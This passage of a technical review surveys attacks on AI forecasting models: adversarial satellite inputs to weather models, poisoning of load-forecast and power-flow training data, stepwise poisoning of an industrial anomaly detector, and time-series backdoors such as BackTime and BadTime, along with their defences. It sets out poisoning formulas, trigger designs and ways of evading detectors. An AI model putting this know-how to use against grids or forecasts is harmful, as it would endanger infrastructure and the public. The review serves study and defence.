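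The detection figures come from a test that favours the defender. Imgrund and colleagues assumed that the weather service knows exactly how much noise its data normally contain, and that this amount never changes. They used a chi-square test to check whether the total noise was higher than expected. Real services know the normal amount only roughly, so the test would work less well in practice. It did catch two older attacks, designed for image generators and robot controllers, more than 95% of the time in five out of six cases, because they needed much more noise.

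However, the test measures only the amount of noise. A detector that looked for the deliberate pattern in the attacker's changes, or compared data from different satellites, might do better. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence, but one test is not enough to establish that.

### What a real attacker would still need

The attack requires the model's parameters, also called weights. GenCast's weights are public, as are those of several other leading weather models. Querying the model would be impractical for an attacker without the weights, because a model that runs once every 12 hours would take about 500 days to process 1,000 queries. Training a substitute model on the published forecasts would also be slow.

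The larger gap is that Imgrund and colleagues changed the grid itself, while a real attacker could change only the observations that go into it. A satellite measures radiation, and data assimilation combines its measurements with the first guess and all the other readings to estimate temperatures, winds and pressures. To produce the right pattern on the grid, the attacker would have to work out which false radiation values would lead to it after assimilation. Imgrund and colleagues respond that their noise cap is conservative, and that future AI models will forecast straight from raw observations, which would let an attacker calculate the false readings directly. This is a reasonable concern about future models, but it does not show that the attack works on current ones.

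The experiment also calculated each set of changes from the correct merged picture, whereas a real attacker would have to send the false readings before that picture existed, using an estimate of it. Because the attack depends on a precise pattern, relying on even a good estimate might weaken it considerably, which the experiment did not test.

The attacker would also have to keep altering the data until someone acts on the forecast. A weather service issues a new forecast every few hours, and a false storm that appears in one and disappears from the next would probably not trigger an evacuation. Each further alteration gives the service another chance to notice. Imgrund and colleagues point out that persistence might also help the attacker, since each altered picture feeds into the next first guess and the changes could be smaller if spread over a longer time.

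Ordinary criminals probably could not overcome these obstacles. A state that operates its own weather satellites would have some of the expertise and would not need to break in to get access.

### More local and smoother changes

Two other 2025 studies focused on making the false data look natural. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) tried to change the forecast for a chosen place to a chosen value without changing the rest of the map. They first tested three existing attacks on a model of North American weather. Looser limits on the attacks brought the forecast closer to the target, but also caused more errors elsewhere and made the false data easier to spot.

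FABLE separates the weather data into slow and fast variations before changing it. For example, if two neighbouring temperatures are 10 and 12 °C, their average of 11 °C is the slow part and the difference between them is the fast part. Changing them to 9 and 13 °C alters the difference but not the average. FABLE does this across time, latitude and longitude, and puts most of its changes into the fast part. The false map therefore keeps the broad shape of the original and most of the usual similarity between neighbouring places.

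Deng and colleagues report that FABLE hit its targets about as well as other methods while staying closer to the true data. But in a test with ten US cities as targets, the setting that hid the changes best hit the targets least accurately.

The models in these tests were much simpler than those a weather service uses. One was a version of FourCastNet, an AI weather model from Nvidia, that predicted a single variable on a grid with points about 600 km apart at the equator. The other had an average temperature error of 3.4 °C. The method may work on better models, but these results do not show how much noise it would need.

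In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet on a much finer grid and with 20 weather variables. Their method, WAAPO, limits the changes to chosen variables and a chosen region, and penalises jagged patterns and unrealistic values. They tried to make the forecast for one day ahead look like the conditions expected five days ahead. Altering only the surface temperature worked almost as well as altering all 20 variables. When they altered temperatures only over South America, the forecast changed only there but did not fully match the target. They suspect that FourCastNet dilutes local changes by mixing information between regions.

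They describe the changes as smaller than random noise that FourCastNet is known to tolerate. In total size, the temperature-only changes were 57% of that noise and the South American ones 11%. But this comparison covers the whole globe and all 20 variables, and the attacks left most of those values unchanged. The temperature-only attack changed only one variable, so its typical change to an altered value was about 2.5 times the random noise (0.565 × √20). The South American patch covered 60,000 of the roughly 20.8 million values, and by the same calculation its typical change was about twice the noise. A check that compared the region with the first guess might well find changes this large. The unchanged variables could also reveal the attack, because a real warm spell changes pressure and wind as well.

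All three studies assumed the attacker had the model's weights and could change the grid directly. They found that AI weather models respond far more strongly to carefully chosen changes than to random ones. Only the GenCast study based its limit on an estimate of what an attacker could control, so its numbers are the most useful of the three, despite the gaps described above.

### Should weather services have waited?

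Imgrund and colleagues recommended delaying the large-scale use of AI weather models "unless the underlying data sources can be fully trusted" and notified GenCast's developers. By then ECMWF was already running AIFS every day. Imgrund and colleagues list AIFS among the open models but did not attack it.

No weather service can meet the researchers' condition. Global forecasting depends on satellites, ships and stations from dozens of countries, and the researchers themselves accept that a determined attacker could compromise a trusted source without anyone noticing. Taken literally, their advice would rule out AI forecasting for good. It would also make forecasts less accurate, because GenCast outperforms the best conventional medium-range system both on ordinary days and on extreme events.

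Physics-based forecasts start from the same observations as AI forecasts, so false satellite data would reach them too. The studies did not test their altered data on a physics-based model, so it is unclear how much of the weakness is specific to AI. A physics-based model would probably not grow a hurricane in two days from such tiny changes, because real storms do not develop that way. If so, a service that runs both kinds of model would see them disagree sharply.

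Imgrund and colleagues found this defence inadequate. If a service ran the conventional model only when the AI forecast an extreme event, it would never check a forecast from which an attacker had removed a storm. A disagreement between the two models would not prove an attack either, since AI models sometimes predict a storm earlier than conventional ones.

The first objection does not apply to ECMWF, which runs both AI and physics-based systems every day, so a hidden Katrina would still appear in one of them. The second is sound, but forecasters routinely deal with conflicting models, and a disagreement over a hurricane two days away would at least make them look at the data. The evidence is therefore a good reason for weather services to keep their physics-based systems running, but a much weaker reason to switch off their AI models. The danger would grow if a service retired its physics-based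 system to save money, because it would lose the forecast most likely to expose the false one.

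## Poisoning the records a forecast learns from

Poisoned records, unlike a falsified live feed, keep distorting forecasts after the attacker has gone. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, note that the damage to a neural network can last until the next retraining. Retraining helps only if someone has repaired the records first, because otherwise the model learns the same error again. If an operator always trains on the latest two years of data, unrepaired records would stay in the training set for two years.

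### How false records become wrong parameters

Take the simplest possible model, which has one parameter, *c*, and forecasts the same demand for a given hour every day. True demand in that hour is always 8,000 MW. Ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear model, chooses the *c* that makes this sum as small as possible, where each yᵢ is a recorded load:

Σ (yᵢ − c)²

The answer is the average of the records. Now an attacker raises 30% of the records by 20%, to 9,600 MW, and the average becomes

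0.7 × 8,000 + 0.3 × 9,600 = 8,480 MW

The forecast is 480 MW, or 6%, too high, even though the other 70% of the records are all exactly 8,000 MW, because squaring the differences gives distant values a large influence. Robust regression methods reduce that influence, for instance by fitting the median, which would still be 8,000 MW here.

Real models add terms for the hour, weekday, month and temperature, but the calculation is nearly the same. Least-squares parameters are weighted sums of the recorded loads, so if randomly placed alterations raise the records by 6% on average, every forecast rises by about 6%.

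Raising records at random is indiscriminate poisoning, which makes the model worse in general. Targeted poisoning makes it wrong in chosen conditions and leaves it accurate otherwise. Suppose an operator's records show demand of 7,000 MW on 20 °C days and 9,000 MW on 30 °C days, so a straight line through them rises by 200 MW per degree. An attacker lowers only the 30 °C records by 5%, to 8,550 MW, and the line now rises by 155 MW per degree. Forecasts for 20 °C days are still correct, but in a 35 °C heatwave the model forecasts 9,325 MW when real demand is 10,000 MW. Changing some of the records by 5% has caused an error of almost 7% when the grid has the least spare capacity. A backdoor is a form of targeted poisoning in which the attacker also chooses the pattern that triggers the error.

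### Choosing which records to change

Random alterations waste effort. A more careful attacker has to solve two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

Attacker: choose the altered records (x′ᵢ, y′ᵢ) to maximise Σⱼ (f(xⱼ; ŵ) − yⱼ)²

Operator: ŵ is the w that minimises Σᵢ (f(x′ᵢ; w) − y′ᵢ)²

Here f is the model, w its parameters and x its inputs, such as the hour and the temperature. The index i runs over the training records, and j over the later forecasts that the attacker wants to spoil. A perturbation limit caps the change to each record. In a targeted attack, the attacker would instead minimise (f(x₀; ŵ) − t)², where x₀ is the set of conditions the attacker chooses and t is the false forecast the attacker wants for them. The attacker does not set ŵ directly, because the operator calculates it by training the model as usual.

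The outer problem is slow to solve because testing each change means solving the inner problem again by retraining the model. The network researchers built for MISO took up to 30 minutes to train for each local area. At 30 minutes each, 1,000 trials in a row would take nearly three weeks.

Linear regression allows a shortcut. Its fitted parameters are

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy′

where X is the table of inputs and y′ the column of recorded loads. Adding δᵢ to one load record moves the forecast for conditions x₀ by hᵢ × δᵢ, with hᵢ = x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ. The attacker can calculate these influences once, without any retraining, and spend the changes where they count most. In the one-parameter model, every record has the same influence, 1/n. Two years of data hold 730 records for the chosen hour, so moving the forecast by 480 MW takes 219 changes of 1,600 MW each. In the heatwave example the influences have different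 signs, and lowering the 30 °C records or raising the 20 °C ones would both pull the 35 °C forecast down.

Liang, He and Chen (2019), in *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, derived a formula that quickly estimates the poisoned regression model without retraining it. They searched for damaging changes by combining line search, which tries different step sizes in one direction, with simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. They then used the regression solution to build attacks on other models, including neural networks. On public data from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012, the method corrupted the forecasts even with an outlier detector in place. According to *Data Poisoning*, a review of attacks on power grids by Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), Liang, He and Chen altered the loads, the temperatures,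 and both together, and the forecasts were vulnerable each time.

Outlier removal alone is weak protection because it catches only records that stand out from the rest, and an attacker can optimise the changes so that no altered record stands out.

### What the load-forecasting benchmarks found

The oldest evidence comes from cruder attacks. In *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, Luo, Hong and Fang (2018) multiplied loads in the same competition data by random factors, trained four kinds of model on the result and forecast the following year. Hong (2017) described it on his blog as the first paper to formally address cybersecurity in load-forecasting research. Support vector regression, which ignores small errors and counts larger ones in proportion to their size instead of squaring them, held up best. Linear regression came a close second, and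 fuzzy interaction regression, whose parameters are ranges instead of single numbers, did worst. All four models, including a neural network, failed to give satisfactory forecasts once the attack became large.

In a follow-up paper, *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022) measured how large the errors became. They trained on hourly loads and temperatures from 2005 and 2006 and tested on unaltered data from 2007. They repeated each attack ten times, with different random records each time. The expected rise in the table below is the share of altered records multiplied by the average increase, as in the 8,000 MW example.

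| Records altered | Average increase | Expected rise in forecast | MAPE, linear regression | MAPE, support vector regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.22% | 6.31% |
| 40% | 25% | 10% | 9.23% | 6.39% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 17.41% | 6.91% |
| 40% | 75% | 30% | 27.50% | 8.45% |
| 70% | 50% | 35% | 32.52% | 19.77% |
| 90% | 75% | 67.5% | 64.19% | 60.69% |

Linear regression's errors are close to those expected from the simple arithmetic. Under the larger attacks they are a few points below the expected rise, which would make sense if the clean model's forecasts for 2007 were about 2% too low. In that case, raising the records by 2% would have cancelled the bias, and the MAPE might have improved.

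The direction of the changes mattered more than their number. When Luo and colleagues altered 70% of the records by anything from −90% to +90%, the errors mostly cancelled and linear regression's MAPE rose only to 6.91%. When they raised the same share of records by 0 to 180%, the MAPE reached 60.14%.

Support vector regression's lead over linear regression was much wider in 2022 than in 2018. The 2022 version used a Gaussian kernel, a way of fitting curves whose performance depends heavily on settings the forecaster chooses, so another operator with other data might not see the same advantage. On clean data, the 2022 version was less accurate than linear regression.

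Few real attackers would behave like this. The smallest attack in the table drew its changes from a normal distribution with a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so nearly a third of the altered loads were lowered and about one in fifteen more than doubled. It also changed about 7,000 hourly values, and comparing each with the hour before would flag many of them. The benchmarks measure well how much random corruption a model can absorb, but they are a poor guide to what a patient attacker could do with a few well-chosen changes.

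Later work has largely kept this design. *Robustness of short term wind power forecasting* simulated many random attacks on six wind-power models, and none forecast accurately under very strong attacks. Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, randomly altered up to 80% of New England load records from 2013 and 2014, trained on the altered data, and tested on 2015 loads. They consider data manipulation especially dangerous because it is covert, but an attacker who falsified 80% of two years' records would have trouble hiding it.

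### Moving the model a little at a time

Routine retraining lets a patient attacker get around the checks. Suppose an operator rejects any new record that differs from the model's forecast by more than 3%, and trains each new model only on the latest batch of records. True demand is 8,000 MW. The attacker raises every record by 2%, to 8,160 MW, which passes the check, and the next model forecasts 8,160 MW. The attacker then sets the next batch 2% above that forecast, at 8,323 MW. After five retrainings the forecast is 8,833 MW, more than 10% too high, and no record has failed the check. Keeping older, unaltered records in the training set would slow the drift, because each new batch would move the forecast only part of the way towards the false values.

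The operator's accuracy score might not reveal the drift either, because it compares forecasts with recorded demand, and both move together if the attacker controls the records. The benchmark researchers could test their poisoned models on clean data, which an operator under attack may not have. The control room would still notice real demand falling short of the forecast if its live measurements came from a different source.

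*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) tests gradual poisoning on a detector that monitors a plant's sensors. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses recent readings and then tries to reconstruct them. After training on normal operation, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large difference between the actual and reconstructed readings raises an alarm. The operator periodically retrains it on new readings that raised no alarm.

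The attacker in this study controls one sensor, for example the one that measures the water level in a tank. The aim is to report a low level while the tank is full, so that the pumps keep filling it until it overflows. Reporting that immediately would set off the alarm. The simpler of the study's two methods goes through these steps:

1. Calculate a series of readings partway between the normal series and the false one.
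2. Try it on a copy of the detector, and take a smaller step if the alarm goes off.
3. Send the series that passes, and let the operator retrain the detector on it.
4. Start again from there, until the detector accepts the full attack.

The other method works backwards through the detector's training to calculate how each poisoned reading changes the finished detector. With either method, the attacker must solve the two-level problem without the poisoned readings raising an alarm. Normal readings must also not start to raise alarms after retraining, because a burst of false alarms would prompt someone to investigate.

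Kravchik and colleagues simulated seven attacks with data from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. When the detector examined two consecutive readings at a time, the stepwise method got all seven attacks accepted after 1 to 11 poisoned series. When it examined 30 at a time, six attacks succeeded, after 5 to 39 series. Ten months earlier, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik, 2020) had reported that a detector of this type withstood all ten relevant attacks in the same data set. The difference suggests that the result depends heavily on the poisoning method and the detector's settings.

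Even in the later study, the attacker often had to send more poisoned data than the original training set contained, and normal changes in the plant could undo such slow poisoning. Using two detectors with different sequence lengths also made the attack harder. In one test on artificial signals, a single detector accepted the attack after 5 or 8 poisoned series, but the pair accepted it only after 62.

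These tests targeted an alarm system, so they do not show how far a demand forecast would drift. But a load model has the same weakness if it learns from recent records and helps decide which ones to accept.

### Models that replace power-flow optimisation

Some models are used to set how much power stations produce. Optimal power flow calculations find the cheapest combination of power station outputs that meets demand and keeps every line within its limit. Operators often need to solve them every 15 minutes, and conventional solvers struggle to keep up as wind and solar power make supply more variable. Researchers therefore train neural networks on solved cases to predict station outputs directly from demand.

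A fast answer is useless if it would overload a line, and designs differ in how they handle the limits. Agah, Li and Mohammadi poisoned three designs, each trained on 200 demand cases for a model grid with 200 buses. Using a method adapted from the Swiss temperature attack, they changed the demand figures by up to 75% in the direction that most increased the network's error. In the table, the gap is the distance from the best possible answer, as a percentage of that answer. The violation is the average distance from the nearest solution that respects the limits.

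| Design | How it handles the limits | Gap, clean data | Gap, poisoned | Violation, clean data | Violation, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty method | Training adds a cost for breaking a limit | 11% | 220% | 0.06 | 30.0 |
| DC3 | Equations complete a partial answer, then ten correction steps move it towards the limits | 1.7% | 277% | 0.10 | 33.3 |
| LOOP-LC | A fixed mapping places every answer within the limits | 3.8% | 11% | 0 | 0 |

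DC3 was the most accurate design on clean data and the worst after poisoning, so an operator could not have used an ordinary accuracy test to pick the safest design. LOOP-LC never broke a limit because its mapping comes from the grid's equations rather than from training, so false training data cannot corrupt it. Poisoning still tripled the gap, which would mean more expensive electricity. The guarantee also covers only the demand that the model receives, so with a falsified live reading it would produce a workable plan for the wrong demand.

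The damage figures need some caution because a 75% change is very large. Agah, Li and Mohammadi argue that it would be hard to spot because most values in their data were small, but an engineer who knew a substation's usual demand would probably notice it. They also chose changes that raised the error of a given network, without solving the full two-level problem, so a better attack might do similar damage with smaller changes.

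Operators can check the training cases by solving a sample again with a conventional solver, which produced them in the first place, and comparing the answers. If the demand in a case was altered but the original answer was kept, the two answers would not match. Load histories cannot be checked this way, because nobody can recalculate how much electricity customers used in the past.

### Who could reach the training data

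Agah and colleagues attribute the shortage of poisoning research to a common assumption that training is secure. That assumption is reasonable for an archive that few people can change, but less so when the data come from many outside parties.

Federated learning gives outsiders the most direct access to a forecast's training. Each customer's smart meter trains a copy of the model on its own readings and sends only the resulting update to the control centre, which combines the updates. This protects privacy, since detailed readings can reveal when people are at home or asleep, but the operator never sees the training data and so cannot check them. Husnoo, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting*, consider an attacker who controls some meters, possibly by adding new ones, and falsifies their data to cause indiscriminate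 errors. One meter among a thousand would have little effect if the centre gave each update the same weight and limited its size. Without a size limit, one meter could outweigh the rest by sending a huge update.

| Study | What the attacker changes | What the attacker knows | Who could plausibly do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Hong and Fang | A large share of the load history | Nothing about the model | An insider, or an intruder who can write to the archive |
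| Liang, He and Chen | Loads, temperatures or both | Enough of the data to estimate the regression model | An insider; for temperatures, also someone at the weather supplier |
| Kravchik and colleagues | One sensor's readings | The detector's parameters and retraining schedule | An outsider could reach the sensor, but would probably need inside help or a state's resources for the rest |
| Agah, Li and Mohammadi | Demand figures in files that pass between two programs | The data and, roughly, the network's design | An insider, or an intruder on an engineer's computer |
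| Husnoo and colleagues | Readings on the meters they control | The training method, the model's design and the training data | A customer could change the readings, but would hardly know other customers' data |

Knowledge of a forecasting model is usually easier to get than write access to its training records. An outsider could plan changes to the records using a substitute model trained on public data, but to make those changes they would still have to get into the archive or the systems of someone who supplies it.

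Some suppliers routinely have that access. PJM's rules, for example, let utilities correct up to four months of their hourly loads. A model might train on two years of such records and learn each month separately. If someone at the utility raised this year's January loads by 5%, half of the January records would be false and the forecast for the utility's area next January would be about 2.5% too high. The effect on the whole region would be smaller. An outsider with the password of an employee who makes these corrections could do the same and present the change as a routine meter correction.

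## Hidden triggers in forecasting models

A model trained on inflated January loads overestimates demand every January, so the control room eventually sees the error. A backdoor is much harder to notice because the model goes wrong only when its input contains the trigger.

Operators usually judge a model by its mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) on data it did not see during training. If those data do not contain the trigger, a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one. Test data from a tampered archive can make this worse, because the attacker's false values come right after each planted trigger, and the test counts the backdoored model's forecasts of those values as accurate.

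### What a trigger looks like

A multivariate model reads several series together, such as the loads of many substations, and forecasts all of them. To plant a backdoor, an attacker inserts a trigger and a target pattern into the past records of some of the series. The trigger is a short disturbance, and the target pattern is the false sequence that the model is meant to learn to forecast after the trigger.

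| Hour | Substation A, true load | Substation A, altered record | Substation B, untouched | What the attacker writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | 400 MW | 400 MW | 310 MW | Nothing |
| 14:00 | 404 MW | 403 MW | 312 MW | Trigger, +3 |
| 15:00 | 407 MW | 396 MW | 315 MW | Trigger, −4 |
| 16:00 | 411 MW | 404 MW | 318 MW | Trigger, +4 |
| 17:00 | 418 MW | 397 MW | 326 MW | Trigger, −3 |
| 18:00 | 430 MW | 390 MW | 335 MW | Target pattern, −10 |
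| 19:00 | 436 MW | 380 MW | 339 MW | Target pattern, −20 |
| 20:00 | 428 MW | 390 MW | 331 MW | Target pattern, −10 |

The attacker adds each change to the last untouched value, 400 MW. From many such sequences, the model learns that a pattern of +3, −4, +4, −3 MW comes before a dip. Months later, the attacker writes the same pattern into one afternoon's live readings, and the model forecasts 380 MW for an evening peak that reaches 436 MW. On other days its forecasts are normal.

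The wobble is only 1% of the load, but the altered record for 17:00 is 21 MW below the true load because it leaves out the afternoon's rise. Triggers are easier to hide in readings taken every few minutes because the true value has less time to move away from the starting point.

### BackTime

*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) described the first backdoor attack on multivariate forecasting. The attacker can change the training data but does not control the training. The attacker must also write the trigger into the live readings later, calculating it from earlier values because a reading cannot be changed once the model has used it.

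The attack prepares the training data in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary forecasting model and find the moments at which its forecasts are worst. In a trial on traffic data, these were the easiest moments to poison.
2. Choose the series to attack.
3. Train a generator, a small neural network that produces a trigger for each chosen moment from the values just before it and the relationships between the series. A substitute forecasting model trains on the poisoned data in alternation with the generator, which adjusts its triggers to bring the substitute's forecasts closer to the target pattern.
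4. Write the finished triggers and target patterns into the records.

Each trigger has a fixed maximum size. A penalty also pushes the generator to make each trigger's values add up to roughly zero, which makes the trigger fluctuate like ordinary noise.

Lin and colleagues poisoned 3% of the time steps in the training data and 30% of the series. Each model read 12 time steps and forecast the next 12. The trigger lasted four steps and the target pattern seven. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average size of the forecast's miss in each data set's own units, averaged over three types of neural network. In the last two columns, a smaller number means the forecast followed the attacker's pattern more closely.

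| Data | Ordinary error, clean training | Ordinary error, poisoned training | Distance from attacker's pattern, clean training | Distance from attacker's pattern, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 17.52 |
| Traffic (PEMS04) | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 26.17 |
| Traffic (PEMS08) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 21.48 |
| Weather station | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 15.49 |
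| Power transformer (ETTm1) | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.41 |

On the traffic data, the poisoned models followed the false pattern about as closely as they normally follow real traffic. Their ordinary accuracy did not reveal this. The lower errors on three of the data sets probably reflect variation between training runs, since poisoning is unlikely to have improved the forecasts.

The attack also works, though less well, when the operator's model is of a different type from the attacker's substitute. In a test on the PEMS03 dataset with a FEDformer network as the substitute, the poisoned data reduced the distance between another network's forecasts and the target pattern from 28.63 to 20.83. That network was TimesNet. For a FEDformer trained on poisoned data, the distance was 14.05. A fixed random trigger did almost as well on FEDformer (15.70) but had no effect on TimesNet, so the generator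 matters most when the attacker does not know which model the operator uses.

The 3% figure understates how much data the attacker has to change, because it counts the moments of attack and each one overwrites 11 time steps. If none of them overlapped, the attack would alter a third of the record for each chosen series and about a tenth of the whole data set. Lin and colleagues still report an effective attack at half this rate.

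Two anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal data look like and flag departures, did little better than chance at finding the altered stretches. But Lin and colleagues did not consider that an operator could compare the training data with an older copy, which would reveal every change.

The access the attack requires is a bigger obstacle. The PEMS03 data come from 358 road sensors, so the attacker would have to falsify the records of about 107 and later control the live readings of the same ones, which would be hard for an outsider. A utility employee who can correct past loads and also handles the live data might be able to do both for that utility's own area. Someone with control of the live feed could also attack the forecast without a backdoor, but would have to work out a harmful change from the model or a copy of it. A backdoor lets the attacker choose the false forecast in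 advance.

### Longer forecasts and delayed effects

BackTime's target pattern has to fit into a 12-step forecast. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the forecast to 720 steps, or 30 days of hourly data. The false pattern fills the first 55% of the forecast, about 16 days.

BadTime assumes a much more powerful attacker than one who can only poison the training data. The victim sends its data and model design to an outside company for training, and the attacker controls that company's platform. The attacker can therefore change the training procedure too, and BadTime gives the poisoned examples extra weight so that they still influence the model despite being far outnumbered by clean ones. It also splits the trigger among the data series that most influence the forecast target, and times each piece to match the delay with which that series usually affects the target. Temperature,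 for example, can affect electricity demand several hours later.

Xiang and colleagues tested six models on seven data sets, mostly with 96-step forecasts. On average, BadTime's forecasts were 0.288 away from the target pattern on a standardised scale, 57% less than BackTime's 0.673. The average ordinary forecasting error rose by less than 1%. BackTime had almost no effect at this length, since models with no backdoor were about 0.72 away. BadTime had less control over longer forecasts, and its distance from the pattern rose from 0.336 at 96 steps to 0.505 at 720. The attack still worked with 1% of the training examples poisoned.

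The same study casts some doubt on how well BackTime avoids detection. On three power-transformer data sets, the two detectors that Lin and colleagues used separated BackTime's poisoned data from clean data moderately well, scoring 0.60 to 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.48 to 0.58 on BadTime's triggers on the same data sets.

Operators buy models and computing from outside companies, so a hostile training supplier is a plausible threat, though a rarer one than false records. A supplier that controls the training could also do damage in simpler ways, but with BadTime the model would still pass the customer's acceptance test.

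*Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) removes a different restriction of BackTime, whose false pattern has to start immediately after the trigger and at the same time in every series. In the paper's temporally decoupled attack, the trigger also encodes when the pattern should start, so an attacker could disturb the readings now and alter the forecast for a later hour, with a different delay for each substation.

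Liu and colleagues kept BackTime's 12-step forecast length and poisoning rates. On the weather data, the better of their two versions missed the target pattern by 3.5 on average, compared with 23.2 for BackTime. The gap was much smaller on PEMS03, at 17.2 against 22.0, and a simple trigger copied from real data had an average error of 18.6. BackTime was also at a disadvantage because it was not designed for patterns that start at different times.

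The delays in the tests were short. A seven-step pattern in a 12-step forecast can start at most five steps late, which is 25 minutes in the five-minute traffic data. The study's example of an attack on a city's traffic needs a delay of two and a half hours. In hourly power data, a five-step delay would be long enough to span early afternoon to the evening peak.

### Does the share of poisoned data matter, or the number?

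In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in a language model, and that this number stayed roughly the same as the models and their training data grew. If forecasting models behaved the same way, training on more data would give an operator no extra protection.

The forecasting studies do not settle whether the number of poisoned examples an attack needs grows with the size of the training archive. BackTime, BadTime and the temporally decoupled attack all set the amount of poison as a share of the training data, and none kept the number of poisoned examples fixed while enlarging the archive. In BackTime's smallest test, a rate of 1.5% on PEMS03 came to about 236 moments of attack, which is close to 250 only because of that data set's size.

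A fixed number of poisoned samples would also make up a much larger share of a forecasting archive than of a language model's training data, where 250 documents are a tiny fraction. Two years of hourly readings from one substation amount to only 17,520 values. In that archive, 250 attacks of 11 hours each would alter 2,750 values, or 16%, which would be much harder to hide. If an attacker has to alter more values as the archive grows, more data would help the operator.

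### TimeGuard

Most defences against backdoors were designed for models that sort images or text into categories. Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TIMEGUARD*, adapted 13 of them to forecasting and found that none worked well. Some check each example as a whole, but an attack on a few series leaves most of the example clean, which hides the tampered part. Others look for examples that the model learns unusually fast, but in forecasting the poisoned examples soon look like the rest. Programs that inspect live inputs did little better than chance and made forecasts take from 4 to more than 100 times as long.

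TimeGuard, published in May 2026, checks each series separately, uses two tests to select the stretches most likely to be reliable, and trains the model only on those. One test briefly trains a second model of the same design to work backwards from later values to earlier ones. The planted link runs forwards, from trigger to pattern, so poisoned stretches should be harder to reconstruct in reverse. The other test measures how closely each stretch resembles its nearest neighbours, because an attacker who repeats a pattern creates many near-copies. TimeGuard starts with the stretches that pass both tests and gradually adds more, up to half the data.

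Nguyen and colleagues tested TimeGuard mainly against BackTime, against a fixed random trigger and against a trigger adapted from an attack on classification models. On PEMS03, BackTime brought an undefended model's forecasts within 14.2 of its target pattern. With TimeGuard the distance was 39.3, and the ordinary error rose by only 2.5%. An attacker who knew how TimeGuard worked and adjusted the poison to evade both of its tests reduced the distance to 30.6, so the defence still worked, though less well.

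The results were less encouraging on ETTm1, the power-transformer data, where ordinary errors rose by 8% to 14%. A 14% rise would take an operator's MAPE from 2% to about 2.3% every day, in exchange for protection against an attack with no publicly known case. TimeGuard also increased the forecasts' distance from BackTime's pattern only from 0.81 to 1.44, while models with no backdoor were 2.58 away on the same data in Lin and colleagues' tests. The two studies used partly different networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good part of the backdoor may have survived.

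Another gap is that the study counts any move away from the attacker's pattern as an improvement, so a forecast could score well and still be wrong. Against the random trigger on PEMS03, the defended model's forecast was 104.7 away from the pattern, nearly six times the model's ordinary error. An operator could not tell from that figure whether the forecast was close to the real traffic.

TimeGuard also cannot help an operator whose training supplier is the attacker, because the supplier would have to run the defence. Its main tests do not cover the temporally decoupled attack. Training with TimeGuard took 1.58 times as long as usual, a small delay for a model that trains in half an hour.

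### Federated learning

Federated learning, the method behind the smart-meter scheme that Husnoo and colleagues studied, lets several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each participant sends a central server only the parameters of its own trained copy, and the server averages them:

w_global = (1 / N) × Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the set of parameters from participant i, and N is the number of participants. The server sends the average back and the process repeats.

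In *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks* (2026), Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Koblenz tested how far one participant can harm the others. They used half-hourly electricity readings from 20 Australian homes, recorded between July 2010 and June 2013, to forecast each home's load, solar output and net demand (load minus solar output). They put the homes into groups of two with one attacker in each, so half of all the participants were hostile. An attacker in a group of two supplies half of the group's average, compared with a fifth in a group of five.

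The poisoning attack altered the attacker's readings at every time step, while the backdoor altered them only between 10:30 and 12:30. For both attacks, the researchers compared random changes with changes generated by a neural network trained to maximise a substitute model's forecast errors. The table shows how much the largest changes raised the honest homes' errors, with the backdoor's effect measured only in the hours it targeted. The defence columns all refer to the neural network's changes, and a negative number means the forecasts were better than the shared model's forecasts without any attack.

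| Forecast and attack | Random changes | Generated changes | Groups of five | Weighted averaging | Local retraining | All three defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load, poisoning | +20% | +46% | +1% | +4% | −11% | −17% |
| Solar, poisoning | +41% | +131% | +35% | +2% | −2% | +1% |
| Net demand, poisoning | +27% | +27% | +9% | +4% | −13% | −18% |
| Load, backdoor | +14% | +10% | −4% | +13% | −4% | −12% |
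| Solar, backdoor | +16% | +45% | +14% | +10% | 0% | +1% |
| Net demand, backdoor | +22% | +27% | +8% | +21% | −4% | −11% |

The results of Sievers and colleagues do not fully support their conclusion that generated changes are consistently more harmful than random ones. Random changes did more harm in the backdoor attack on load forecasts and about the same harm in the poisoning of net demand forecasts. Generated changes harmed solar forecasts most. The researchers suggest that solar output follows a similar curve in every home, so a change that misleads one model will probably mislead the others.

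The changes were also large and could reach 0.9 on normalised data, where the forecasts' ordinary error was around 0.1. The server would not detect them, since it receives only parameters, but the attack is little evidence of what a cautious participant could do with small changes.

Unlike BackTime's backdoor, this one is triggered by the time of day, so the attacker never has to touch the live feed. But it also goes off every day, so an operator who scored the forecasts hour by hour would find it almost at once. The solar version showed up even in the overall score, because errors outside the target hours rose by 17% to 25%, compared with only 2% to 5% in the load forecasts.

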